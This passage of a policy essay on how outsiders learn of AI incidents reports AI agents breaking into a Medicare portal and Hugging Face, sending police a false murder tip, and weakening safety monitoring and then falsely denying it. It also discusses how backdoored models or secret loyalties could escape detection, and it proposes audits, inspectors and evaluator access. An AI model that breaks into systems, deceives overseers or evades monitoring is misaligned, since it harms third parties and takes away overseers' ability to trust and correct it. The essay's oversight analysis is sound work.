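| Claude submits visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, in late September | 8 October |
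| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in mid-August | 10 September |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 21 July |
| Claude sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | July | Anthropic, in late September | Early October |

The Medicare case has the most complete timeline. The portal held statistics, and the agent reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any individual's records, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported. The company took about 58 days to notice and another 26 to tell the government:

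58 + 26 = 84 days

OpenAI then sent its warning to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency responsible, read it the next day, took four more days to tell Australia's cyber intelligence agency, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The government therefore added twelve days to the delay. OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

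A planned American rule would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). It was still under White House review in October. The 72 hours would start when an organisation has good reason to think an incident has happened, so the comparable figure for OpenAI is 26 days, almost nine times as long. The rule would not have applied to OpenAI, because it covers the victims of break-ins, and OpenAI's model carried out the break-in.

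OpenAI has since published many more cases. Fortune counted 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, so the public generally learned of them three to five months late. On 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and in one case the agent then falsely denied it. Both cases are worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on a company's logs. Voluntary lists can also be incomplete. Görgen notes that OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach but omitted it from a list published days later, and calls this concealment. OpenAI may also have omitted the breach because it wanted to finish its investigation.

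### Accidents and secrets

We cannot infer from the 84 days in Australia how long a company could hide an attempt to gain power. Nobody ordered a model to file a false murder tip, and most of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew what had happened. Once it knew, it told the police within a couple of weeks. The people responsible for a deliberate act know about it immediately, so how long outsiders take to learn of it depends on how well those people keep the secret.

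Deliberate acts could be easier or harder to find than the accidents. A plan to dominate a ministry would involve contracts, staff and years of work, whereas the visa applications were 20 web forms among an enormous number of model actions. But the accidents left traces on other people's computers, and the developers had no strong reason to destroy their records. A secret loyalty trained into an unreleased model might leave no trace outside the company.

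After finding the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in its own records for signs of internet access. It then had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Claude found the four break-ins the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. The search is good evidence that a willing company can check its records for past incidents, but it would be much weaker evidence if someone had trained the model doing the reading to overlook certain things.

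The new federal practices are not designed to detect deliberate abuse by a developer. They define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions by an AI agent that break its operator's limits. If a chief executive told a model to break into a rival's network, the model would be following instructions, so the break-in would not count. NIST, NSA and CISA also classify the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, which seems to exclude most secret loyalties. Both acts might break other laws, but a company could follow all ten practices without mentioning either.

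### Models nobody outside has seen

Outsiders know least about what unreleased models can do and what their developers use them for. The public learned that OpenAI was running a model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer restrictions, because that model helped break into another company. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and released models to grow as developers use AI to speed up their own research.

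California's quarterly summaries give a state office some information about internal use, but the developer writes them, and they deal with catastrophic risk. The developer does not have to disclose who may use its best model, how much computing the model gets, or how it compares with a rival's. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). These reports are valuable, but outsiders cannot use one company's reports to measure its capability lead, because that requires running the same tests on several companies' best internal models.

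Delay matters more if research accelerates. At ten times the 2025 pace, 84 days would yield as much progress as about 28 months at the old rate, well beyond the twelve-month threshold for a capability lead. A quarterly summary could then describe a model the company had already replaced.

### Audits, inspectors and required access

Three remedies would give outsiders a better view. The table gives their rough yearly costs for five developers, assuming each auditor, inspector or evaluator costs $400,000 a year including overheads.

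| Remedy | Staff | Yearly cost | What it would be best at finding | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audits | 10 per company | $20 million | Weak internal controls and missing records | The company picks and pays the auditor |
| Resident inspectors | 20 per company | $40 million | Misuse that managers have ordered | Inspectors grow too close to the company, or the government abuses their access |
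| Required access for outside evaluators | 60, shared by all five | $24 million | Capability leads | Theft or leaks of the strongest models |

Even the most expensive of these would cost about 0.03% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, so money is not a serious obstacle. Computing would add little to the cost, judging by how little the Zero Energy runs cost.

An audit is the easiest to introduce because the September accord already calls for one. For the audit to be useful to anyone outside the company, the auditor would need a legal right to see internal logs and publish its main conclusions, and someone other than the company should choose the auditor. Even then, an auditor who visits once a year could miss a project that starts and finishes between visits.

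Resident inspectors would be harder to avoid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two at every nuclear power plant, with access to nearly everything on site. An inspector at an AI company could see who was using the best model and ask why. But inspectors who spend years at one site may adopt the company's views, so the nuclear regulator rotates its own. Inspectors at an AI company could also take trade secrets to a rival or, under a vindictive administration, look for ways to punish the company for criticising the government.

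Requiring developers to give evaluators access would best address the largest blind spot, because one team could run the same tests on every developer's strongest internal model. If evaluators came every 90 days, they would first see a new model an average of 45 days after it began running. A law could instead require the tests before a developer first used a new model widely inside the company. This would slow research a little and give developers a reason to call a new model a minor update. The law would therefore have to define a new model by something measurable, such as its test scores or the computing used to train it.

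Developers should therefore have to give evaluators access first, while their models are still close in ability, and inspectors should move in if one company pulls far ahead. The main findings should go to Congress and at least one allied government's institute as well as the White House. Officials who depended on the leading company, or wanted its models for their own purposes, could see every warning and do nothing if only they received the reports.
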